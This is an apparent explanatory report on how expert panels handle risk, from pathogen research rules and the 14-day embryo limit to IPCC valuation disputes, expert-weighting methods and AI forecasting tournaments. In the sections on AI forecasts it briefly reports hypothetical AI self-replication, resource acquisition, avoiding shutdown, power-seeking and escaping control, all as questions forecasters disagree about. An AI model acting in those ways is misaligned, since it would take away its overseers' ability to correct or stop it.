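The Covid-19 pandemic reopened the question. Scientists still dispute its origin, and American politicians focused on US-funded research in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes Covid-19. In May 2024 the White House issued rules that required special reviews for more studies than before but were narrower than a proposal that had alarmed many scientists the previous year (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, Science, 2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the rules an A minus but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

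In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a policy to replace the existing rules. The NIH and other agencies paused 40 projects that year. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dates from 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ more transmissible or bringing back an extinct one, if the result could seriously harm society. Borderline projects go to a single national review body, and a researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover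 privately funded research, or work done only on computers unless it involves certain foreign organisations.

The policy requires the review body to include certain fields, among them microbiology, biosafety, law enforcement and ethics. Epidemiology and risk analysis are not required, although the body may add other fields. The policy also does not require lay members. It only encourages universities to include local residents on their own committees, a weaker provision than the one Cambridge adopted in 1977.

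This approach largely avoids the question that divided Lipsitch and Fouchier. Officials have to judge whether an experiment could make a germ more dangerous, but not how likely the germ is to escape, so a project in Fouchier's laboratory and the same project in a poorly run one fall under the same ban. Selgelid had recommended judging experiments on a spectrum, but the government set a single cutoff.

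The policy also sets no numerical threshold for risk. It counts a project as potentially dangerous if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with a "non-trivial likelihood". One passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter controls for more than a decade, said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*, the American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were too broad and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its strategy chief wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and better training instead.

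A draft biosafety policy that the NIH published in August 2026 has drawn less notice but may do more to narrow the gap between the estimates. It would replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar, which cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and would also cover natural germs that cause human disease. Institutions would have to report every confirmed or potential laboratory infection and every incident at the two highest safety levels, according to the agency's summary of the changes (NIH, 2026). Calculating an accident rate from those reports would also require the number of hours people work at each level, which Lipsitch and Inglesby could not find in 2014.

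## How were disputes settled when they turned on values?

Marc Lipsitch and Ron Fouchier could have narrowed their dispute over the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic by finding out how often workers fail to notice an exposure. Data like that cannot show whether it is wrong to destroy a ten-day-old human embryo, or whether economists should put a lower price on a death in India than on one in Germany. Official bodies have faced both questions. In 1984 a British committee proposed a limit on embryo research that became law and is still in force. In 1995 the IPCC completed a report on the economics of climate change whose summary conflicted with its main text.

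Nobody can score either body for calibration, because a statement such as "the embryo deserves some protection" has no outcome to compare it with. We can still judge three other qualities. A forum is fair if people with opposing views get a hearing and a reasoned answer. Its result is clear if those who must follow it can tell what it requires, and durable if it survives new evidence and new people. A result can have some of these qualities and still be morally wrong, as with laws that permitted slavery, which were clear and lasted for centuries.

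### The Warnock Committee's question

The birth of Louise Brown in 1978 showed that in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which joins egg and sperm outside the body, could produce a healthy child. IVF also gave scientists living human embryos to study and discard, and no British law covered the practice. In July 1982 the government set up a committee of inquiry under Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher. Its 16 members came from medicine, law, theology, biology and other fields.

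The committee received evidence from nearly 300 organisations and specialists, and 695 letters and submissions from the public. In *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, Hammond-Browning (2015) examined 97 organisations' submissions on embryo research and found 33 in favour, 36 against and 28 with no clear position. The letters were more hostile. By November 1983 officials had counted 284 objecting to experiments on embryos, and only eight supporting IVF.

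Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, described how the committee discarded three questions before it found a workable one. Many people first asked when life begins, but eggs and sperm are also alive and human, so the answer does not show how anyone should treat an embryo. Others asked whether an embryo has rights. It had none in law, so they could only be asking whether it ought to have some. The third question was whether an embryo is a person. Warnock thought this sounded like asking which species a bird belongs to, except that there are no agreed criteria for being a person. That left the question of how society ought to treat an embryo, and she wanted the members to face it openly as a matter of value.

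### Why fourteen days

Robert Edwards, a pioneer of IVF, argued that embryo research was right because embryos feel no pain and the research would help infertile couples and prevent inherited disease. Warnock objected that by this rule a scientist could keep an embryo alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate. The majority accepted Edwards's point about benefits but wanted research to stop early, while an embryo was still only remotely connected to any future baby.

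The members spent all of 9 November 1983 discussing whether to allow embryo experiments and where to stop them. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin reconstructed the meeting from government files that became available in 2016. A briefing paper listed three possible cut-off points: five to six days, when an embryo begins to implant in the womb; eleven to twelve days, when it finishes implanting; and fourteen days. The officials who wrote it warned that such limits tended to follow how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive, so a technical breakthrough could remove the reason for them.

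Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist, gave a different kind of reason. At about 14 or 15 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the body begins to form from it. Until about then, an embryo can still split into identical twins, so the number of individuals it will become is not yet settled. According to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*, an official American report had already proposed the same limit in 1979, and Britain's Medical Research Council had since recommended it too.

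Warnock did not claim that biology dictated the answer. She called the judgement "intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental", and added that morality without sentiment would be no morality at all. The facts about twins and the streak made 14 days a sensible limit, but they did not show that an embryo starts to matter then. She argued for a fixed number on practical grounds. Embryos develop at slightly different speeds, and inspectors cannot easily check when a streak formed, whereas "everyone can count up to 14", she said, in a remark quoted in BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*. According to The British Academy's *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years*, the committee also wanted a line that later discoveries could not shift.

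### The dissenters

Seven of the committee's 16 members dissented on embryo research. Three opposed all research that destroyed an embryo. The other four accepted experiments on embryos left over from IVF treatment but opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee approved that practice by only nine votes to seven.

The three thought it wrong to create an embryo and then deliberately destroy it, because an embryo may become a person. Warnock replied that an egg may also become a person if certain conditions are met, and nobody mourns lost eggs. Her opponents could answer that a researcher who makes an embryo in order to destroy it is responsible for its loss in a way that no one is for eggs lost naturally. The philosopher John Harris objected to the limit for a different reason. He argued that if potential matters, it is present before the primitive streak appears as well as after,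 and the streak shows only how many potential people there are.

Warnock saw "no halfway" between some research and none, so the three dissenters could not get a compromise. They could only set out their objections to the majority's view in a statement included in the report. The anti-abortion group LIFE called those objections "woefully weak-kneed".

The committee was less open about how it used its evidence. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* points out that the government never published the submissions and that nobody explained how they had affected the recommendations. Hammond-Browning found only one submission, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, that clearly expressed the position of the committee's majority, that an embryo's value grows as it develops. The committee plainly did not just count opinions, but outsiders could not check how it had weighed them.

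The philosophers Peter Singer and Deane Wells thought that a panel of people trained in ethics would do better than a committee chosen for its range of backgrounds. Warnock agreed that training would have saved the members a lot of time on definitions. But she saw no reason why trained people would agree on the real issues, or why anyone else should give up a belief about birth and death because an expert said so. In her view, a philosopher could help a committee understand what it was deciding, but had no special authority over the decision.

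### From report to law

In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have stopped embryo research, though it never became law. Over the next five years scientists campaigned together while their religious opponents split among themselves. Supporters of the research also shifted their emphasis from treating infertility to preventing genetic disease.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 closely followed the committee's proposals. Research on an embryo has to stop at 14 days, or when the primitive streak appears if that is earlier, and anyone who keeps an embryo longer commits a crime. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects research and fertility clinics. The committee had wanted lay members on such a body, so that scientists would not be the only people judging other scientists'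 work.

Franklin attributes the law's survival to a bargain that let scientists continue controversial work in return for very close supervision. More than a dozen countries, including India and China, have adopted the same limit. A later review by a parliamentary committee found Warnock's foundations "still sound", according to BioNews' *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*.

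### When the limit began to restrict research

For its first 26 years the limit stopped almost nobody, because scientists could not keep embryos alive that long. In 2016 an American and a British team grew them for up to 14 days and then ended the experiments. The following events have put the limit under pressure:

- In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many scientists follow, took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of forbidden work. It set no new limit and called for public discussion before any country allowed such research. National laws stayed in force.
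- In 2024 the HFEA recommended that Parliament extend the British limit, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Its board had considered the view that scientists should first learn more from the period they were already allowed to study.
- In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body, recommended a maximum of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to pass day 14 would have to justify a time limit for each project, which the HFEA would enforce.

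Parliament has not yet changed the law. The council's reason for 30 days is again partly biological, because the longer period would let scientists study the closing of the tube that becomes the brain and spinal cord. The council also drew on a public dialogue that included a citizens' summit of 110 people.

The history supports an objection to judging forums by durability, because a lasting compromise can entrench an arbitrary line. It is hard to explain why a 13-day-old embryo may be destroyed but a 15-day-old one may not. Hammond-Browning thinks the limit has acquired a moral significance that it did not have in 1984. Scientists who want to study the causes of miscarriage now have to overcome that significance as well as the original arguments. People who oppose all embryo research, meanwhile, have seen a compromise they never accepted become the respectable moderate position.

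Warnock's supporters can reply that the law needs an exact line somewhere, and that Parliament can move it. Voting ages are arbitrary in the same sense, since nobody gains political judgement on a particular birthday, but a fixed age is still better than having an official assess each voter. The 14-day limit made it clear to both scientists and the public what research was allowed. Franklin and Jackson's *The 14 day rule and human embryo research* (2024) draws lessons from the rule's stability for governing other new biology. According to a Christ's College, Cambridge account of their work, the rule increased public confidence in stem cell research and other techniques that struggled for acceptance elsewhere.

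This is a good argument for having a line, but a weaker one for keeping it at 14 days. The limit's long survival is also less impressive because for most of that time it didn't restrict what researchers could do. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, asked in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* whether the limit had ever been a moral constraint. She noted that scientists called for an extension once they could use one, and that the public had learned about the benefits from the people who stood to gain most.

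Promises of benefit are forecasts, so this part of a dispute about values can be checked against results. The record is mixed. Supporters said embryo research would help prevent inherited disease, and by 2015 the HFEA had approved embryo testing for more than 300 conditions. The cures that scientists expected from embryonic stem cells have come much more slowly. A list of what researchers promised in 1984 and 1990, with the results, would help Parliament judge the promises now made for a 30-day limit.

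### How the IPCC approves a report

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the panel's officers choose each chapter's authors from among them. Other experts comment on a first draft, and both experts and governments comment on a second.

Government delegates then meet to approve a short summary for policymakers line by line. They normally need consensus, so a few determined countries can block a sentence. Authors attend and can object if the wording departs from their chapters. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them. Acceptance means that they consider the chapters a balanced account of the research, not that they agree with every statement. Authors may then make small changes to bring a chapter into line with the summary.

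This works best on factual questions, where authors can answer a delegate by pointing to the evidence. But one number in the 1995 report was a value judgement.

### The price of a death

The economist David Pearce, of University College London, led the chapter on the damage from climate change. The economists whose work the chapter assessed had to put a price on each death so that they could add deaths to other losses, such as failed harvests. They started from what people pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra $150 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Together they receive $1.5 million for one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. Workers with a fifteenth of the income might accept $10 each, which gives a value of $100,000.

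Samuel Fankhauser, one of the chapter's authors, had estimated how many extra people would die each year if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. He valued each death at $1.5 million in rich countries, $300,000 in middle-income countries and $100,000 in poor ones.

| | Extra deaths a year | Value of each | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (mostly rich) countries | about 23,000 | $1.5 million | $34 billion |
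| Other countries | about 115,000 | $100,000 to $300,000 | $15 billion |
| World | about 138,000 | | $49 billion |

One death in six occurred in the OECD, but those deaths made up 70% of the cost. Valuing every death at $1.5 million would have raised that cost to $207 billion and increased Fankhauser's estimate of total climate damage by more than half. The choice therefore affected both whether the table was offensive and how much the world should spend on cutting emissions.

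Pearce and his colleagues could say that the figures measured how much people give up for safety, not what anyone is worth. They could also argue that a poor country that spent $1.5 million to prevent one death from heat would lose the chance to save many more people with vaccines.

That is a sound reason for a poor country to use a low figure when it spends its own money, but it is much less convincing when rich countries cause the harm. A factory owner who poisons a village well cannot excuse it by showing that the villagers could have paid only a little to prevent it. The low figures also made emissions cuts by rich countries look less worthwhile. The Global Commons Institute, a small campaign group in London, publicised the calculation, and India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to other governments to reject the idea that the value of a life should depend on income.

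Economists could already reduce the problem by giving more weight to a dollar in a poor country, because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If it matters 15 times as much to someone with a fifteenth of the income, $100,000 in the poor country counts for as much as $1.5 million in the rich one, and the two deaths are valued equally. Pearce, Fankhauser and Richard Tol published weighted estimates in 1997. But whether to use weights, and how large to make them, are also value judgements.

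### A summary at odds with its chapter

Delegates failed to agree on the summary in Geneva in July 1995 and finished it in Montreal in October. They wrote that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries, and that life has meaning beyond its monetary value. Pearce refused to rewrite the chapter and described the argument as one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He and some of his colleagues dissociated themselves from the summary. The IPCC published the chapter and the summary in one volume in 1996.

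Pearce was right that the chapter reported the published research, and that governments should not rewrite an assessment of research because they dislike the results. But the delegates were disputing whether the sum workers accept for dangerous jobs, even if estimated correctly, is the right measure of a death that somebody else causes, and economics alone cannot answer this. Warnock had made her committee separate such questions from the factual ones at the start. At the IPCC, the value judgement stayed inside a calculation until the governments met to approve the summary, when little time was left to discuss it.

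The procedure was fair in one important respect, since it gave poor countries real power to object, but it produced little clarity. An official who wanted to know how to count deaths would find prices in the chapter and a refusal to endorse any method in the summary, which was easy to keep to because it required nothing of anyone.

The IPCC later brought in philosophers, including the Oxford moral philosopher John Broome, who was a lead author of a chapter on ethics and economics for the 2014 report. Governments still fought over the summary, and at the approval meeting in Berlin they removed figures that sorted countries' emissions by income, because the grouping might have influenced who had to pay for cuts. The figures remained in the underlying report.

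## Which ways of combining expert judgement have proved accurate?

The delegates who disagreed about the price of a death were arguing over values, so no later measurement could show who was right. Most panels that advise on danger also have to estimate facts, such as how many people a virus would infect or how soon AI will manage a given task. Researchers can check some of these estimates and have used the results to compare ways of combining expert opinions. An average of many opinions is usually more accurate than most of the individual opinions in it. It is less clear whether some people's opinions should get more weight than others', or whether experts become more accurate by arguing with each other.

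### Cooke's method

In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed the Classical Model, which, unlike the American procedure for earthquake studies, scores experts on their past accuracy. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe it as the best-known way of testing experts before combining their estimates.

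Experts first answer test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. The experts give three values for each question. For example, an expert asked how high a river rose in last year's worst flood might answer 2, 4 and 9 metres. This means the expert sees a 5% chance that the true figure is below 2, a 50% chance that it is below 4 and a 95% chance that it is below 9.

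These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about 4.5 true answers fall in each of the two middle ranges and 0.5 in each of the two outer ones.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected in ten questions | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
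| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Calibration score | | 0.10 | 0.55 |

To get the score, the analyst multiplies each count by the natural logarithm of the count divided by the expected count, adds up the four results and doubles the total. An empty range adds nothing. Expert A's total is 2 × (2 ln 4 + 3 ln 0.67 + 3 ln 0.67 + 2 ln 4), or about 6.2, and Expert B's is about 2.1. A standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts these totals into scores of 0.10 and 0.55. The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert's results would be at least this far from the expected counts by chance.

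Expert A was overconfident, since four of the ten true answers fell outside ranges that should have held nine. Expert B may have scored well just by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores. B gets 85% of the weight if A and B are equally informative, and 73% if A's information score is twice B's. The analyst can also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it.

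The panel's estimate is then a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the three values each expert gives is easier and more common, but it can produce a different result. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 10 and 20, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 30 and 40. Averaging the values gives a range of 20 to 30, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two methods in 33 studies. The averaged values failed a standard calibration test in 18 studies, and the equally weighted average of the distributions failed in one.

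### Tests on unseen questions

Those 33 studies were done between 2006 and 2015 for clients such as the British government and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. That is a strong reason to test experts, but it doesn't show that weighting them by their test results improves the panel's estimate.

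Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when the analysts scored both on the questions they had used to set the weights. This result may not carry over to other questions, an objection that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raised to an earlier comparison of this kind.

Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80% of each study's test questions and tried them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in 1,000. The advantage came from precision, as the weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones. Their calibration score was only about 75% as high, so someone who mainly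 fears false certainty might still prefer equal weights.

An earlier test had been less favourable. The decision analyst Robert Clemen removed one question at a time from 14 studies, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Cooke's weights won in nine of the studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke replied that this test is unfair to his method because removing a question always shifts weight away from the experts who did best on it. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails they deserve equal weight, so the panel's chance of tails is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert four to one, and the panel's chance of tails is only 32% when it is tested on the missing tail.

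The example shows a real bias, but it uses experts with opposite views and a single kind of question, so it does not show how much the bias mattered in Clemen's studies. Cooke also has a stake in how his own method is judged. His method lost some comparisons outright. In a study from San Diego, the weighted panel did worse than equal weights, no matter what share of the questions was used to set the weights.

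A more basic problem is the small number of test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions cannot establish whether someone is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two people's calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Most of the 33 studies used between 7 and 17 questions. The gap between Expert A's 0.10 and Expert B's 0.55 depends on where four answers fell.

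*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) describes another flaw in the score, which treats every question as a separate test even though one event can affect several answers. If all ten questions concern floods in the same unusually wet year, a good expert may guess too low on most of them for that reason alone. The paper proposes a correction that would count those ten related questions as fewer than ten.

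### Do field and status predict accuracy?

Many committees choose experts by reputation instead of testing them. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, examined how well this works. From the 1980s to 2003, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a country's military spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

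On average, the experts were no more accurate than if they had given all three possible outcomes the same probability, and simple formulas that extended recent trends were more accurate. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. Specialists on a region were hardly more accurate than well-informed people who specialised in something else. Having a doctorate or more years of experience made little difference, and economists, political scientists and journalists did about equally well. Experts whom the media sought out were, if anything, less accurate.

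How people reasoned affected their accuracy more than their field did. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big theory.

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer a set of technical questions, then compared the predictions with the results. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did well. The researchers recommended consulting broad groups, asking structured questions and giving feedback.

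Knowledge still improves accuracy where people have had a chance to learn the answer. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which teachers at a technical college scored significantly better than its students on technical questions. Teachers have seen many similar problems and learned from the mistakes, whereas someone predicting what will happen to a government sees few similar cases and may wait years to find out the result.

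Tetlock's later work showed that some people do forecast politics well. His team recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011. He called the most accurate 2% superforecasters, and they remained unusually accurate in later years. Like Cooke, he chose people by their results. The Forecasting Research Institute has since brought superforecasters and specialists together to see whether they would agree about AI.

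### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate and pandemics. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers gave participants incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

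The two groups remained far apart. The final medians were the main result of the study the institute released with *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

| Median chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Humans go extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The specialists in the AI rows are those who worked on AI, and the last row covers all the specialists. After four months of argument, the AI specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

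In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172. Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. It may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

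On AI progress both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters more so.

| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance specialists gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
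| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results favour the specialists' view of AI progress. Each of the four was between two and four times as likely on the specialists' forecasts. The results are far from independent, because a person who underestimated language models in 2022 would have been wrong on all four. The combined ratio is therefore closer to the ratio for a single question than to the 65 to 1, approximately, that comes from multiplying all four together.

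Specialists were not better than superforecasters at judging the pace of technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, almost twice the superforecasters' forecast, but machines removed only 0.01 million. People who work on a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly, which would have made specialists' forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

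### What the two camps in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about

The institute's adversarial collaboration was smaller. In it, 22 people tried to find out why the concerned camp put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

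A crux brings two camps together only if they expect different answers. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and thinks an alarming test result has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030. The forecaster would move to 24% if the result appeared and 14% if it did not, and so expects that estimate to stay at 20% on average (0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 14). A sceptic who gives the result only a 20% chance expects the worried forecaster's estimate to average 16% (0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 14).

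The best cruxes the participants found were much weaker than this. One of the strongest was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Neither camp had moved far towards the other by the end.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed on more than one would expect from the headline figures. Both put the chance of extremely capable AI by 2100 at close to 90%, so the sceptics did not expect the technology to stall. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mainly about whether capable AI would cause an irreversible disaster this century. The concerned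 group thought such systems could acquire goals that conflict with people's and gain the power to pursue them. The sceptics thought that this would take longer, that people would respond to warnings, and that killing everyone is very hard. They also wanted stronger evidence before accepting a claim with no precedent.

### The record of LEAP's first forecasts

Some of the forecasts that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made in 2025 are already out of date. One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Only one had been solved at the time. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040, and about 20% by 2030.

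In 2026, AI produced or helped produce proofs for two of the Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September, ten months after LEAP published its first report, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of the company's internal systems that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after several independent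 programs had checked it.

If the question resolved now, the median expert's 60% would get a Brier score of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The least confident quarter of experts, who gave less than 30%, would score worse than 0.49. But a single event is weak evidence of anyone's calibration, and the timing surprised people more than the event itself. Other forecasters were also too cautious. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance as of November 2025 in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, a question the user isinlor posted in 2020.

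The question has not formally resolved, because LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, says so. *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a Forecasting Research Institute interview with Dan Mayland, explains that a proof must appear in a qualifying outlet and win general acceptance, and that at least two years must pass after publication. Mayland therefore gave only a 2% chance for 2027, compared with 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

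The 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", although AI has now solved two of the problems. Mayland, who read the rules, will score well on it, and so will anyone who answered "no" because they thought AI was hopeless at mathematics. The 2030 question could go either way. The Clay institute took seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, and if it took as long again, recognition would come in 2033.

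Mayland's higher figure for 2030 relied heavily on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In early 2025 Hassabis said his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, and the press later suggested it was Navier–Stokes. He was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, though OpenAI solved it first. Other industry leaders have been less accurate. Murphy and colleagues quote Elon Musk, who said in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. A leader's forecast about a project already under way may deserve more trust than one about intelligence in general.

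LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days, was also too low. The best score at the time was 19%, and the median expert expected 75% on the benchmark's first three tiers by the end of 2030. Of the experts, 23% expected 90% or more. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised and harder fourth tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), so it has very probably passed 75% on the easier tiers, about four years before the forecast date.

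### How the panel has updated

The panel revised its views in its eighth survey, which the institute reported in June 2026. The superforecasters had expected less from AI than the experts, but their average rating of its impact by 2040 rose by 0.39 points, about twice as much as the experts' rating.

On one measure, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the longest software task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The median expert expected this to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Both expected about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from one and a half hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, less than three weeks later and before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos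 model, which reached three hours and six minutes, close to the forecast for the end of the year.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as affordable AI that can outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 and, if they did, expected it in 2050. Combining the two medians gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

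The public's median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2037, so the panel would probably have been more accurate without the public's forecasts. Weighting the experts by their accuracy would be harder, because the mathematics questions and the software benchmark all measure the same rapid improvement in reasoning models, which makes them closer to one test question than to several.

### Does accuracy about capabilities carry over to danger?

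Forecasts of AI's abilities and of its dangers are linked, but the strength of the link depends on the forecaster. A forecast of catastrophe combines the chance that very capable AI arrives with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Better evidence about capabilities mostly changes the first of these. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already thought capable AI about 90% likely, so becoming certain of it would raise their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12 / 0.9). The concerned group's estimate would rise from 20% to about 22%. Even an impressive AI result in mathematics could not bring the two groups' estimates together this way.

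The speed of AI progress matters more to the experts on LEAP. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Someone who held those views and then learned that progress was rapid should raise their overall estimate substantially. Their underestimate of AI's abilities would be evidence that they had also underestimated its dangers.

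People also differ in what they think a test score means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. But someone can expect high scores and still think human-level AI is decades away. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Erdil expects human-level AI much later than Lifland does, largely because they disagree about how well benchmarks measure progress towards it.

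Williams asked whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. The proof is good evidence that AI can solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians for more than 160 years, and a system would need reasoning of that quality to outwit people. But whether such a system would try to escape control is a separate question.

The tournament's near-zero correlation between people's accuracy and their fears is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because few of the 38 questions concerned harm from AI, and many concerned unlikely events that did not happen. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then say that artificial general intelligence exists, though that question also concerns capability rather than harm. Superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

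Superforecasters doubt that AI will cause human extinction, but they do not dismiss harm from AI in general. In LEAP's ninth survey, they rated a major harmful event by 2050 as slightly more likely than the experts did.

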